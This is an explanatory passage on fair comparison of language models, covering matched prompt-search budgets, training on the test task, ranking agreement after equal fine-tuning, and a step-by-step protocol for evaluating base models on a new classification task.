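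### Why search budgets must match

Unequal tuning can distort a comparison even if a developer searches for good prompts for both models. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts, a developer who tries 32 prompts on its own model and 10 on a rival's gives its own model a 1.6-point advantage from the extra attempts alone.

Trying the same number of prompts on every model removes that advantage, but it still favours models that are sensitive to the prompt. With 32 prompts each, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points will have a best score about 10 points above its average, while a model with a standard deviation of 1 will gain about 2. The best score is appropriate if users will search as hard as the evaluator did, but the average is a better guide for users who will write one prompt and keep it. A fair search also needs the same development items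 for every model, and enough of them, since Perez and colleagues found that using five examples to choose a prompt barely beat choosing at random.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on seven benchmarks, with six now superseded models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3 Mini. Two automatic methods searched over prompts with up to three examples. One used 16 trials and the other 13, with about 100 validation items on most benchmarks. With each model's best prompting method, accuracy was about 6 points higher on average than with the benchmark's standard zero-shot prompt, and rankings changed on five benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points with the standard prompt but led it by 6.5 when each model used its best method.

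Some of these changes are not meaningful. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 afterwards, but both gaps are within the margin of error. The researchers also seem to have picked each model's best method by its test score, which slightly inflates the gains.

Average accuracy was 61.4% with a plain zero-shot prompt, 66.2% with a zero-shot prompt that included an instruction to produce a chain of thought, and 66.3% with the two search methods. For these instruction-tuned models, adding that one instruction raised accuracy about as much as searching over instructions and examples. Evaluators mostly can't do this with base models, which may not follow the instruction.

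### Models that have practised the task

No choice of prompt can correct for differences in how much models have trained on the test task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines this as using knowledge of the task during training, for example by adding questions and answers to the pre-training text or by choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. It is different from training on the test items themselves, which is cheating or an accident. A base model that has read many multiple-choice questions has an advantage with every multiple-choice prompt, so averaging over such prompts doesn't remove the advantage from the score.

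They measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \delta N + r + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the amount of computation used in pre-training, $c_e$ the point at which accuracy starts to rise above random guessing, $r$ the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ random noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\delta$ is the advantage of newer models for the same computation.

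Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in points, before and after:

| Test | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
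| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |

None of the gaps after fine-tuning was statistically significant. In the ARC and HellaSwag rows, the newer models' advantage depended on the form of the question. They were no better in the cloze formulation, which scores each answer as a continuation of the question. On MMLU, the gap fell to 0.8 points with cloze prompts. The newer models had apparently become better at answering questions with lettered options without knowing more.

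As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the advantage themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. This put the copies 8.6 points ahead on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced these leads to 0.6 points.

After the adjustment, accuracy still rose steadily with pre-training computation, which explained nearly all the variation. So this much fine-tuning clearly didn't hide all the real differences between models. But the result concerns models with equal computation and doesn't show that newer models are no better in practice. Someone who uses a base model as released benefits from its practice with the task, and the unadjusted score includes that benefit.

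The method also takes a lot of data. On MMLU, fine-tuning on 6,400 examples roughly halved the computation at which older models began to beat guessing, and 64,000 examples lowered it by a factor of more than 20. In a 2024 preprint of the same study, the researchers acknowledge that some evaluators can't afford the computation, that task data may be expensive or unavailable, and that they could hardly correct for a developer's training on private data. However, the fine-tuning data need not closely resemble the test, since the MMLU training questions also closed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag.

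### Agreement between rankings

If unequal practice distorts model rankings, equal practice should make the rankings from different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 24 benchmarks and 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training data at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on validation data, and scored it with zero-shot prompting.

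Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are better. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights. A single factor, which rises with pre-training computation, explained 70% of the variation in their scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. Equal fine-tuning may remove unfair advantages, but it could also remove specialised skills that a user would care about. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call what they measure a model's potential and recommend it as a supplement to direct testing.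 They also point out that many benchmarks no longer provide training data and that some companies make it hard to fine-tune their models.

For base models, perplexity on recent web text can substitute for fine-tuning and takes less compute. The ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51.

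### A protocol for a new classification task

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare several base models on a new four-class task and has about 1,350 labelled items. The numbers below follow from the earlier worked case, where accuracy is about 70% and the interaction between model and prompt has a deviation of 3 points.

1. **Decide what to measure.** Zero-shot prompting suits the question of what pre-training taught. If users will supply examples, the test should include them. If users will fine-tune the model, so should the evaluator.

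2. **Divide the data.** Keep 1,000 items for the test, 250 for development and 100 as a pool of examples. With fewer than about 400 labelled items in total, it is better to use them all as test items and stay with zero-shot prompting. Even then, only a gap of about 7 points would be significant.

3. **Write 20 formats.** They should differ in wording, layout and label words, and each should end where a label would naturally follow. Score the labels by log-likelihood, with the same normalisation for every model.

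4. **Check that the models answer the question.** On 50 unlabelled inputs, add up the probability that each model gives to the four labels, and read some of its free continuations. If the labels get only a few percent, rewrite the format for all the models.

5. **Run a pilot on the development items.** Test each model with ten of the formats, first without examples and then with eight, two per class. Each few-shot prompt should have its own random examples and order. This takes 5,000 evaluations per model. For each condition, record the average accuracy and how much the gap between models varies from prompt to prompt.

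6. **Choose the condition.** Zero-shot prompting is the better choice if every model gives usable answers, examples raise no model's accuracy by more than about 5 points, and the gap between models varies no more than it does with examples. Few-shot prompting is better if a model is close to guessing without examples, or if the labels follow a convention that the instruction can't convey. A deviation estimated from ten prompts is typically off by about a quarter, so small differences between the conditions should not decide the matter.

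7. **Run the main test.** Give every model the same 20 prompts on all 1,000 items, which takes 20,000 evaluations per model. If that is too expensive, give each item one randomly drawn prompt, the same for every model, or use PromptEval.

8. **Report the average gap and how it varies.** Calculate its uncertainty by resampling both prompts and items. Publish every prompt, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of prompts on which each model leads.

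Beyond about 20 prompts, more test items help more than further prompts do:

| Prompts | Test items | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.7 |

Like the earlier worked case, the table assumes independent sampling errors, so the real thresholds are usually somewhat lower. A measured value from the pilot can replace the assumed 3 points. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes the general method, generalizability theory. It estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, then calculates how many items or raters a target reliability requires.

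To measure the best attainable performance, the evaluator should replace the main test with a search over prompts. Trying 32 prompts on the 250 development items takes 8,000 evaluations per model. The evaluator then runs the best prompt once on the test items.

Equal fine-tuning is worth adding when developers trained their models differently or won't disclose how they trained them. With only 350 labelled items outside the test set, most of the training data would have to come from other classification tasks in the same format. Every model should get the same data, the same candidate learning rates and the same validation items. If a model leads only before fine-tuning, its lead probably comes from earlier training on similar tasks. That lead helps someone who will use the model as released, but not someone who plans to fine-tune it.
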